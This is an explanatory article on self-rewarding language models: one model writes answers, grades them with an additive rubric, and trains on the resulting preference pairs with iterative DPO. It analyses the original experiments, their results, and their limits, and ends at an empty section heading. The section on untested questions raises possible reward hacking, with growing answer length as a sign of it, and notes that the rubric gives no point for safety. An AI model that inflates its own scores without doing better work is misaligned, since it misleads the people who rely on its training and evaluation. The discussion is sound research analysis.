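# Self-rewarding language models: training one model as both policy and judge on prompts from a seed dataset

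## What a self-rewarding language model is

A self-rewarding language model produces its own training signal. Given a prompt, such as a request to explain how a mortgage works, the model writes several different answers. The same model then grades each answer, usually with a short justification and a score. Training then makes the best-graded answer more probable relative to the worst-graded one, and the updated model repeats the process on new prompts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

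The procedure starts from a seed dataset, a fairly small collection of prompts and answers written by people. No person ranks the answers to the later prompts, which are imitations of the ones in the seed dataset.

The policy is the model when it answers prompts, which is the role training is meant to improve. The judge is the model when it grades answers. In a self-rewarding model, both are the same network with the same weights, and only the prompt differs. In the original method, the reward is a number used to sort the answers, and training uses only the resulting order.

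### Human feedback and its frozen reward model

After pretraining, a language model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. The usual remedy has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes its three stages. First, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Next, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and human labellers pick the better one in each pair. These choices train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher with the reward model, minus a penalty for moving far from where the policy started. The penalty is included because the reward model is only accurate on answers similar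 to those it was trained on.

The reward model stays frozen throughout that last stage, so it gains nothing from what the policy learns during training. Yuan and colleagues object to this and to the reliance on human preferences as labels. They argue that human ability may limit the quality of the reward model, and that a system meant to surpass people would need feedback that surpasses people too.

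A self-rewarding language model uses one network both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. "Grade this answer" is an instruction like any other, so training that improves instruction following in general might also improve grading.

The complaint about the frozen reward model is easier to accept. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem called staleness. The reward model is trained on the initial policy's answers, and as the policy changes, its new answers resemble that training data less and less. The complaint about human-level labels is more speculative. Replacing the labellers with the model raises the limit only if the model's judgments become better than theirs, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that. Yuan and colleagues themselves expect the improvement to saturate in realistic settings.

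### Judging by prompt, and what becomes of the scores

The grading technique is called LLM-as-a-judge. A large language model (LLM) is given a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it writes a verdict. Yuan and colleagues use an additive five-point scale, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The judge writes a short justification, then the total score.

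One can also read the judge's verdict from its token probabilities instead of its text. Lee and colleagues show the judge two answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, which gives a graded preference such as 60 to 40. For single answers, they use a scale of 1 to 10 and average the ten possible ratings, weighted by probability. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4.

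Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers influenced an AI judge's preference, especially in smaller models, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem but produces more ties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats an AI judge as a stand-in for the probability that a human would prefer one answer to another, and warns that bias or overconfidence in the stand-in can distort the objective. In a self-rewarding model, the stand-in also changes from round to round.

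The scores then yield preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. If the model writes four answers and scores them 2, 3, 3.7 and 4.3, the answer with 4.3 is chosen, the answer with 2 is rejected, and the other two go unused. If the top and bottom scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair. Pairs do not record the size of the gap between scores, so a pair scored 4.3 and 2 counts exactly as much as one scored 4.3 and 4.

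### From preference pairs to a training loss

To train on such pairs one needs a rule that links preferences to rewards. Most of the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

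The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, it is about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change it.

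In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the labels with this formula and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both steps, which they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They start from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage: the highest average reward, minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the distance between the policy's probabilities and those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model as it stood before this training. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) For any reward function, the policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

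$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ means the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can rearrange the equation to express the reward through the policy:

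$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the two models' probabilities. Write $h(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, $\log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The loss is then

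$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which stays fixed. The logarithms are natural. The coefficient $\beta$ still controls how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the distance penalty is now implicit in the ratios.

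The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta\, h(y)$, the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, and the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers are $+2$ and $-3$. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about one twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the model had moved the wrong way and the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.97.

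Training also gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order. Each pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.38 in the worked case and 0.62 in the swapped one. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO loss does not check whether the judge's label is correct. If the judge picked the worse answer, training still lowers the loss, and the model learns the wrong preference. This does little harm when most labels are right, but it means that a self-rewarding model's gains from DPO depend on how well it ranks its own answers.

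### Repeating the step

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues presented it, trains a model once on a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) repeated the process, a method called iterative DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 human preference pairs, had it write four new answers to each of 20,000 unlabelled prompts, scored the answers with an external reward model, and kept the best and worst for each prompt as a new pair. They then trained again on the old and new pairs together. The model's win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, as judged by a language model and averaged over three runs. The second round added new prompts as well as new answers, so the gain can't be attributed to the new answers alone.

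Yuan and colleagues used this loop but replaced the external reward model with the model being trained. They call the model M1 after supervised training on the seed data, and M2 and M3 after one and two rounds of DPO. Each round starts from the previous model, whereas Xu and colleagues started both rounds from the same supervised model. Yuan and colleagues hoped that M2 would grade better than M1, so that M3 would learn from better pairs.

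### Near relatives

Many methods use AI feedback without being self-rewarding. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model compares two answers to a harmful prompt using one of about ten written principles. Its choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but humans still provide the labels for helpfulness. The combined data is used to train a separate reward model, which supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning.

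Lee and colleagues tested how much performance drops when AI labels replace all human labels, a setup they call RLAIF. They used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label which of two summaries was better, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train a much smaller policy. Human evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the labeller was no larger than the policy, evaluators still preferred the policy's summaries 68% of the time. So the judge need not be larger than the policy, as self-rewarding methods assume.

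A variant in the same work, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model and uses the judge's rating as the reward in reinforcement learning. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the checkpoint from which the policy started, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to that baseline 66% of the time. Yuan and colleagues describe the judge in this work as "fixed but separate", but this variant is closer to their own idea than that description suggests. It still differs because its judge stayed at the starting checkpoint while the policy changed, whereas a self-rewarding model uses the latest policy as the judge in each round.

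Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, builds preference pairs without a grading step. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, treat the dataset's answer to each prompt as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. With their choice of loss function, the training objective has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference model. SPIN therefore needs a reference answer for every prompt, whereas a self-rewarding model needs them only in the seed dataset, because its judge can rank answers to prompts that have no reference answer.

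The reference answers also determine where SPIN stops improving the model. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training converges only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, and they acknowledge that this limits performance. In their experiments, the average benchmark score rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the next, and later gains shrank towards zero. They describe the reference answers as human, but the data came from UltraChat, a corpus of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so in practice another model's answers set the limit. Self-rewarding training has no such fixed target, but it also loses the protection of reference answers, whose quality doesn't fall when the model's judgment gets worse.

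### The family of methods

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes self-rewarding methods as those that use one model as both policy and judge on prompts generated from an external seed dataset. It applies this description to the original method and six successors, which differ in the step they change.

Two of the six, designed for mathematics and reasoning, change how answers are graded. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) samples many answers to a problem and trains the model to prefer the most consistent ones, while process-based self-rewarding grades a solution step by step. Three others try to make the preference pairs more reliable. CREAM gives less weight to rankings that are inconsistent between successive versions of the model, SCIR trains the model's written verdict and implicit reward to agree, and temporal self-rewarding takes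 rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and chosen answers from a later one. Meta-Rewarding trains the model's judging by giving it a third role, in which it compares two of its own judgments, and training it on the result.

Some of these methods fit the description better than others. Prasad and colleagues grade by agreement among the model's own samples instead of having a judge write a verdict. J-Zero falls outside the family because it uses no seed prompts and its judge is a separate network. Chu and colleagues also avoid labelling pairs by the judge's own scores because, they argue, this risks reinforcing the judge's biases.

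## The original procedure, from seed data to third iteration

Yuan and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained. They took their seed data from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote several answers to the same prompt and ranked them. From it they drew two sets of examples, one for answering and one for grading.

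### Building M1

The answering set holds 3,200 demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer. All are in English, come from the first turn of a conversation, and have the highest human rank. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had made the same kind of selection for Humpback, an earlier Meta model, in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. The baseline throughout the experiments is Llama 2 fine-tuned on the 3,200 demonstrations alone.

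The grading set took more work because Open Assistant records which answers people preferred but has no scores or written justifications for a model to imitate. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the baseline model score the ranked answers and justify each score, and they kept the gradings where the scores agreed with the human order. They also removed some of the gradings that gave a 4, because that score was so common. That left 1,630 evaluation examples for training and another 541 for testing the judge.

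Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets together gives M1. Training on the grading data did not make M1's answers worse. In a direct comparison, M1 won on 30.5% of prompts, the baseline won on 30.9%, and the rest were ties.

### The rubric

The judge sees one prompt, one answer and a list of conditions, each worth a point:

1. The answer is relevant, even if it is incomplete.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
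3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It reads as the work of an AI assistant, and it is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
5. It fits the question perfectly, contains nothing extraneous and reflects expert knowledge.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total score. In one evaluation example printed by Yuan and colleagues, the prompt is "Who are you?" A human contributor to Open Assistant had replied, presumably truthfully, that they were an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant to help train one. The judge gives the reply 1 point out of 5, for relevance, and withholds the other points partly because the reply does not come from an AI assistant.

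None of the rubric's five points is awarded specifically for correctness. The fifth comes closest because it mentions expert knowledge. A judge that knows the subject may well mark down an error under another criterion, but the rubric does not require this. There is also no point for safety, so a full and well-organized answer to a harmful request could receive all five points.

The additive form mattered a great deal. Yuan and colleagues first tried the rubric that Li and colleagues had used for Humpback, which also runs from 1 to 5 but works like a multiple-choice question, with the judge picking the score whose description fits the answer. A 3, for instance, is for a helpful answer that looks like an excerpt from a blog or a web page. When the baseline model graded the held-out Open Assistant answers with each rubric, it put a pair of answers in the same order as the human ranking 65.1%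 of the time with the additive rubric and 26.6% with the multiple-choice one.

A judge that guessed would get about half of the pairs right, so 26.6% is worse than chance. The rank correlation with the human order was also negative, at −0.18, compared with 0.25 for the additive rubric. Yuan and colleagues think the multiple-choice form made it hard for the model to break the task into smaller questions. Another reason may be that Li and colleagues wrote their rubric to sort web passages, and categories such as "looks like a blog excerpt" are a poor fit for answers that people wrote for a chat assistant. The comparison used a single model that had not yet been trained on any evaluation examples, so it is unclear how large the gap would be for M1 or for a stronger model.

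### From four answers to one pair

The loop starts with new prompts, which a separate chat model wrote in imitation of the seed prompts. For each prompt, M1 samples four answers at a temperature of 0.7, which keeps some randomness in word choice but favours likelier words. M1 then grades each answer against the rubric three times, also with sampling. Because its scores vary between attempts, the answer's final score is the average of the three.

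In this example, the prompt, answers and scores are invented. A user asks, "Why are my tomato seedlings so tall and thin?"

| Answer (invented) | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: Blames weak light, explains how close to hang a lamp and for how long, and how to repot the seedlings | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| B: Blames weak light and suggests a sunnier window | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| C: "They need more light." | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
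| D: General advice on watering and feeding tomatoes | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

A has the highest average and D the lowest, so the preference pair is A over D. B and C drop out.

If only the second score in each row were used, A and B would tie at the top, and the rejected answer would be C, which is short but right, instead of D, which misses the question. Averaging three scores reduces the effect of such odd judgments. It also makes ties rarer, because a single whole-number score from 0 to 5 has six possible values, while the average of three has sixteen. Averaging would not correct a consistent bias, such as a tendency in M1 to prefer longer answers.

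Yuan and colleagues print a real pair that looks much less clear-cut than A and D. The prompt is a request for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. Both answers list the same eight tips in nearly the same words and are about equally long. The chosen answer names three editing apps and closes with a paragraph of general encouragement. The rejected answer describes what editing apps can do without naming any and ends after the eighth tip. A person might pick either, but training still makes the features found only in the chosen answer, including the closing paragraph, a little more likely and those found only in the rejected answer a little less likely.

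The first round used about 5,000 prompts, with about 20,000 answers and 60,000 gradings, and produced 3,964 pairs. The second used about 15,000 prompts and produced 6,942 pairs. Roughly four in five prompts gave a usable pair in the first round, but fewer than half did in the second. Yuan and colleagues do not comment on the drop. One possible cause is that M2's answers were more alike in quality, or at least in score, and so tied more often.

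### Training on the pairs

Yuan and colleagues then train M1 with DPO on its own pairs to produce M2. They use a β of 0.1 and batches of 16 pairs, and lower the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-7. The supervised stage starts at a rate about five times higher. To produce M3, they train M2 on pairs it generates from prompts that M1 never saw, without reusing M1's pairs.

| Model | Starts from | Training data | Method |
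|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Llama 2 70B | 3,200 demonstrations and 1,630 evaluation examples | Supervised fine-tuning |
| M2 | M1 | 3,964 pairs, written and graded by M1 | DPO |
| M3 | M2 | 6,942 pairs, written and graded by M2 | DPO |

An outside model helped decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint and had it answer 253 validation prompts. Claude 2, a stronger model released by Anthropic in 2023, compared these answers with the previous checkpoint's. At 16 pairs per batch, one pass through the first round's data takes about 248 steps, so the first comparison came before that pass was over. Claude 2 never labelled a training pair, but its comparisons were used to detect when more training stopped helping, so the results may not carry over to a replication without such a check.

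The procedure takes fairly little compute because the model generates and grades all the answers before DPO begins. Reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge has to call the judge throughout training. Yuan and colleagues cite this difference as an advantage over direct RLAIF.

### Did the answers get better?

The main test compares two models on 256 prompts from several public collections. For each prompt, GPT-4 judges twice which answer is better, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.

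M2 won against M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%. M3 won against M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Against the baseline, M3 won on 62.5% and lost on 9.8%. These margins are wide enough that, with 256 prompts, they are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that GPT-4 judged each model's answers to be better than the previous model's.

To check GPT-4's judgments against people's, Yuan and colleagues compared each of the three models with the baseline on 50 of the prompts. Three raters judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided. The advantage over the baseline grew with each round, as it had in GPT-4's judgments. But the raters were the researchers themselves, who may have recognized the later models' answers because they were much longer. The sample was also small. With 50 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of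 about 14 points either way. The raters also never compared M3 directly with M2.

The best-known results are from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts that measures how often a model's answer beats one from GPT-4 Turbo. All the measurements reported here are from 2024.

| | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
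| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's agreement with human order, by pairs | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

M1 scored about the same as Humpback (10.12%), which was trained from the same kind of seed data. Two rounds later, M3 scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4 (15.76%), which is the comparison given in the abstract. The benchmark used the same version of GPT-4 Turbo to write the baseline answers and to judge the models' answers against them.

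The ranking was soon out of date. Later in 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* listed a win rate of 22.57% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as released by Meta, without any self-rewarding training. That model has about a ninth of M3's parameters, and its answers were a quarter shorter. All of these systems are far behind current ones. The differences between M1, M2 and M3 are still informative because the three share a base model and a benchmark, but the absolute scores are now weak evidence of how good the method is.

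The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 adds a fourth model, which reached 22.97%. The gains per round were therefore 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points, which fits the saturation that Yuan and colleagues expect. They report no other measurements for the fourth model, and every run of the full recipe used the same base model and seed data, so it is unclear how many rounds are worth running for another model.

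### Longer answers

The average answer grew from 1,092 characters in M1 to 2,552 in M3. M1's answers were about as long as the demonstrations it learned from, which Li and colleagues selected from Open Assistant and which average 1,072 characters. The growth came in the next two rounds, when the model learned from its own grades.

Language models used as judges, including GPT-4, tend to favour long answers, and the win rates in the table are not corrected for this. Yuan and colleagues say that length may be a factor in the results. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the growth in answer length to the pairing rule. If the judge even slightly favours longer answers, the highest-scored answer will usually be longer than the lowest-scored one, so DPO will train the model to write more, and the next round will start from longer answers. The rubric's fifth point, given for leaving out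 anything extraneous, evidently did little to prevent this.

Some of the added length was probably useful. In the tomato example, A is longer than C because it includes instructions for the user. Win rates alone don't distinguish that kind of length from padding, and only a length-controlled comparison would show how much of the rise from 9.94% to 20.44% would remain.

### Effects on other abilities

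MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, showed a more modest gain. M3 scored 7.25, compared with 6.78 for M1 and 6.85 for the baseline. Any gain is mildly encouraging, since every training prompt had a single turn. From M1 to M3, the score rose most in role-play, followed by extracting information from a text, science and engineering questions, and writing. The combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose less. The AlpacaEval win rate in mathematics did not improve, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later took as its starting point. Yuan and colleagues conclude from the AlpacaEval categories that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

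They also ran nine standard benchmarks with fixed correct answers. Scores fell on seven of them from M1 to M3, so their summary of no loss of ability is generous. ARC-Challenge, which has hard multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, fell from 57.5 to 53.1. Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, fell from 35.5 to 31.9, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, fell by 2.6 points. Only MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and OpenBookQA held steady or rose slightly.

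Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The first is that the Open Assistant prompts have little to do with these tests, and earlier work on RLHF had found similar losses, known as an alignment tax. The second is that on ARC-Challenge and several other tests, the model does not write an answer. The evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and a model trained to write long chat replies may do worse under that format. This second explanation is reasonable for ARC-Challenge, but it does not cover GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model has to write the answer itself. The losses are modest, but they continued from M2 to M3, while the answers kept doing better in GPT-4's evaluations.

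### Did the judge get better?

For each iteration to build on the last, the model has to get better at grading as well as answering. As in the rubric comparison, each model grades held-out answers, and agreement is the percentage of answer pairs it puts in the same order as humans do. Agreement was 65.1% for the baseline, 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3.

The first gain is by far the largest and comes from the evaluation examples, which depend on human rankings. The two rounds of self-rewarding together added 3.0 points without any new grading examples, even though the training pairs do not look like grading tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gain to better instruction following in general. The method was built in the hope of this effect, and the results are consistent with it.

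The gains are also small, and they come from a small test. The 541 held-out examples cover about 190 prompts, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers each. That gives roughly 500 pairs, so the last rise, of 1.3 points, amounts to a handful of pairs. The other measures are mixed. Rank correlation with the human order rose from 0.279 for M1 to 0.331 for M2 and 0.349 for M3. The share of prompts for which the judge got the entire order right rose from 13.1% to 14.3% and then stayed there.

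That last figure looks low next to the pairwise accuracy of 81.7%. A judge that orders four pairs in five correctly should get all three answers to a prompt in the right order about half the time, not one time in seven. The most likely explanation is that the judge often gives several answers the same score, and that the pairwise accuracy leaves those ties out. Such ties are tolerable when making preference pairs, because a prompt whose answers all tie produces no pair. But if this explanation is right, about one pair in five would still be labeled the wrong way round by human standards. The error rate in training could be higher, since the judge then has to rank four answers by the same model, which can be as similar as the two lists of photography tips.

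The experiments also lack a comparison that would directly test the central idea. M3 beat M2 after training on pairs that M2 had graded, but Yuan and colleagues report no run in which M1 judged answers written by M2. Compared with M2, M3 was trained with a slightly better judge, but also on better answers and three times as many prompts. The judge improved by under two points between M1 and M2, so this improvement may have contributed little to M3's gain, and a frozen judge might have produced most of that gain.

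### Why the rejected answers are needed

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that did not use bad answers. They added answers that the model had scored a perfect 5 to the seed demonstrations and repeated the supervised fine-tuning. With 11,254 of these answers, and after some tuning of their weight, the new model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. They found no configuration that helped.

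The judge's measured accuracy may explain why. When M1 gives an answer 5 out of 5, there is a 41.5% chance that people also ranked it highest. With an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, an answer picked at random would be the top-ranked one about 35% of the time, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that an answer is the best one available. M1 is much more reliable at judging which of two answers is better, and preference pairs use only that comparison.

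The source of the text probably matters too. Li and colleagues had successfully used a similar filter for Humpback. Their model wrote prompts for web passages, graded the pairs, and trained on the best ones, and the results kept improving as the amount of well-graded data grew. But people had written those passages, so the model was learning from text it might not have been able to produce. In the failed variant, the model imitated its own answers, so it could at most learn to give its better ones more often. A rejected answer also shows the model what to avoid, which imitation alone does not.

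### What was left untested

Yuan and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not know whether reward hacking can occur in their setup, meaning that the model could learn to raise its scores without writing better answers. The growth in answer length is some reason to suspect it. They also point out that one language model supplies the reward in training and another, GPT-4, does most of the final evaluation. If the two share a bias, training that reinforces it will look like progress in GPT-4's evaluation.

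Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate any of the models for safety. They suggest that a judge whose grading improves might, in the best case, learn to catch unsafe answers that an earlier version would have missed, but the rubric they used to set the reward does not mention safety.

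## What the seed dataset supplies and what it limits

People must supply a good deal of data before a self-rewarding model can start to reward itself. In the original work, all of this data came from Open Assistant: the demonstrations, the human rankings behind the grading examples, and the prompts used as examples for every later prompt.

Yuan and colleagues used the rankings to filter gradings that the baseline model had written. The model learned to grade more like the gradings that passed, so it learned from the rankings only indirectly.

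Adding the grading examples also raised the model's GSM8K score, an effect Yuan and colleagues do not discuss. Llama 2 scored 56.8 before any fine-tuning, 50.7 after fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone, and 60.3 after fine-tuning on both sets. Each grading example gives reasons before the score, which may be useful practice for word problems. But adding the grading examples also lowered the MT-Bench reasoning score from 5.30 to 4.35, so the evidence for this explanation is weak at best.

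### Where the new prompts come from

Llama 2-Chat 70B, the version of Llama 2 that Meta tuned for conversation, wrote the prompts for both rounds and stayed unchanged throughout the experiment. Each request gave it eight example prompts, six from the demonstrations and two generated by a model, and it continued the list. Yuan and colleagues took this method from Self-Instruct, an earlier way of generating training data with a language model. They also used its filters for length, certain keywords and similarity to existing prompts.

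The similarity filter uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, the invented prompts "Give me three tips for growing tomatoes" and "Give me five tips for growing basil" have seven words each and share five in order, so they score 5/7, or about 0.71. "Why do my tomato plants wilt at noon?" is also about tomatoes, but it scores zero against both because it shares no words with them. The filter therefore removes prompts with similar wording but doesn't prevent repeated topics. The two generated examples in each request let new prompts drift a little from the seed, while the six seed examples limit that drift.

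Llama 2-Chat was itself trained with extensive human labelling. Yuan and colleagues contrast their own small seed with the data behind Meta's Llama 2 alignment, which they put at over a million annotations. Llama 2-Chat wrote none of the answers or grades in the loop, so this labelling could influence M2 and M3 only through the choice of prompts. That influence is much weaker than copying its answers would have been, but it still comes from outside the loop.

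Yuan and colleagues prepared the prompts in advance to save time, but they also checked whether the self-rewarding models could have written them. They gave M1, M2 and M3 30 requests, each with example prompts from the seed. They inspected the outputs by hand and found that all three models had produced new prompts in all 30 cases. M2 and M3 tended to write a few prompts, then a separator, and then start answering them, plausibly because they had just been through rounds of training on answering. Someone would have to cut off those answers before using the prompts. Yuan and colleagues did not train on the results, so the check doesn't show how well the loop would run on prompts the models wrote.

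### Training without evaluation examples

Yuan and colleagues describe the evaluation examples as helpful but not strictly necessary, because a model that follows instructions can already grade to some extent. They tested this by starting the loop from the baseline, which was trained only on the demonstrations.

The resulting models did not always follow the scoring format, and when they did, they usually gave a score of 4, which left most answers tied. With the same number of prompts as the main experiment, the first round produced 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the second produced 429 instead of 6,942. About one prompt in nine produced a usable pair in the first round, and about one in 35 in the second.

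Each round still increased the model's lead over the baseline in GPT-4's comparisons, but the two resulting models lagged far behind M2 and M3, and the gap widened in the second round. Yuan and colleagues conclude that evaluation examples help the loop, but this run doesn't show how. The model may have learned less because its pairs were less accurate or because it had so few of them. Separating these explanations would require a run with evaluation examples and a similarly small number of pairs.

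A shortage of preference pairs probably explains much of this. The baseline already ranked about two in three held-out pairs as humans did, so its judgments carried some information. Its main weakness was that its scores varied too little. Removing some of the examples scored 4 from the evaluation data was a small decision, but it may have contributed as much to the supply of pairs as the human rankings did.

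### How much of the judge's improvement came from the seed

Most of the judge's gain in pairwise agreement came with the evaluation examples, but the other measures of judging divide differently.

| Measure of judging | Baseline | M1 | M3 | Gain with the seed | Gain with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| Prompts with the whole order right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
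| Answers scored 5 that people ranked top | 39.6% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.070 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.324 | 0.020 | 0.071 |

The seed accounts for about four fifths of the improvement when measured by pairwise agreement, but self-training accounts for about three quarters of it when measured by either rank correlation. Tied scores could explain the difference. If pairwise agreement ignores ties, as seems likely, a judge that learns to separate tied answers would gain in correlation without gaining much in agreement. This is a guess because Yuan and colleagues do not report how many ties there were. Still, the 13.6 to 3.0 split in pairwise agreement, which is the natural one to quote, probably understates what self-training did.

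All five measures have the same weakness because their test items also come from Open Assistant. M1 learned from one part of that dataset which answers its contributors preferred, and the test used another part, so some of the 13.6 points may reflect the habits of those particular contributors.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives some support for this suspicion. Its experiments fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same evaluation examples, then tested the judge on answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a stable preference, agreement fell from 56.0% to 51.5% after fine-tuning. With so few pairs, that drop could easily be chance, but a gain like the one on Open Assistant should have been visible. In another test, GPT-4 checked the judge's choice of the best and worst of seven answers, and agreement rose from 55.8%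 to 61.7%. Meta had already instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so that model may have had less to learn from the seed than Llama 2 did.

The split is more uneven in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the judge compares single steps in a mathematical solution. All of the measured improvement in judging came from the seed data. Training on the seed raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%, and three rounds of self-training left it at 92.2%. The 72-billion-parameter model rose from 73.4% to 95.6% with the seed and was still at 95.6% after self-training. The test items again came from the same source as the training examples, and another company's model had written the verdicts counted as correct.

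The answers improved even though the judge did not. The smaller model averaged 36.1 over six mathematics benchmarks before any of this training, 51.3 after the seed stage and 55.7 after the last round. A loop can apparently improve the policy without improving the judge, provided that the seed has made the judge good enough. Such a result can be explained without assuming that judging and answering improve each other.

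### Weak gains in reasoning

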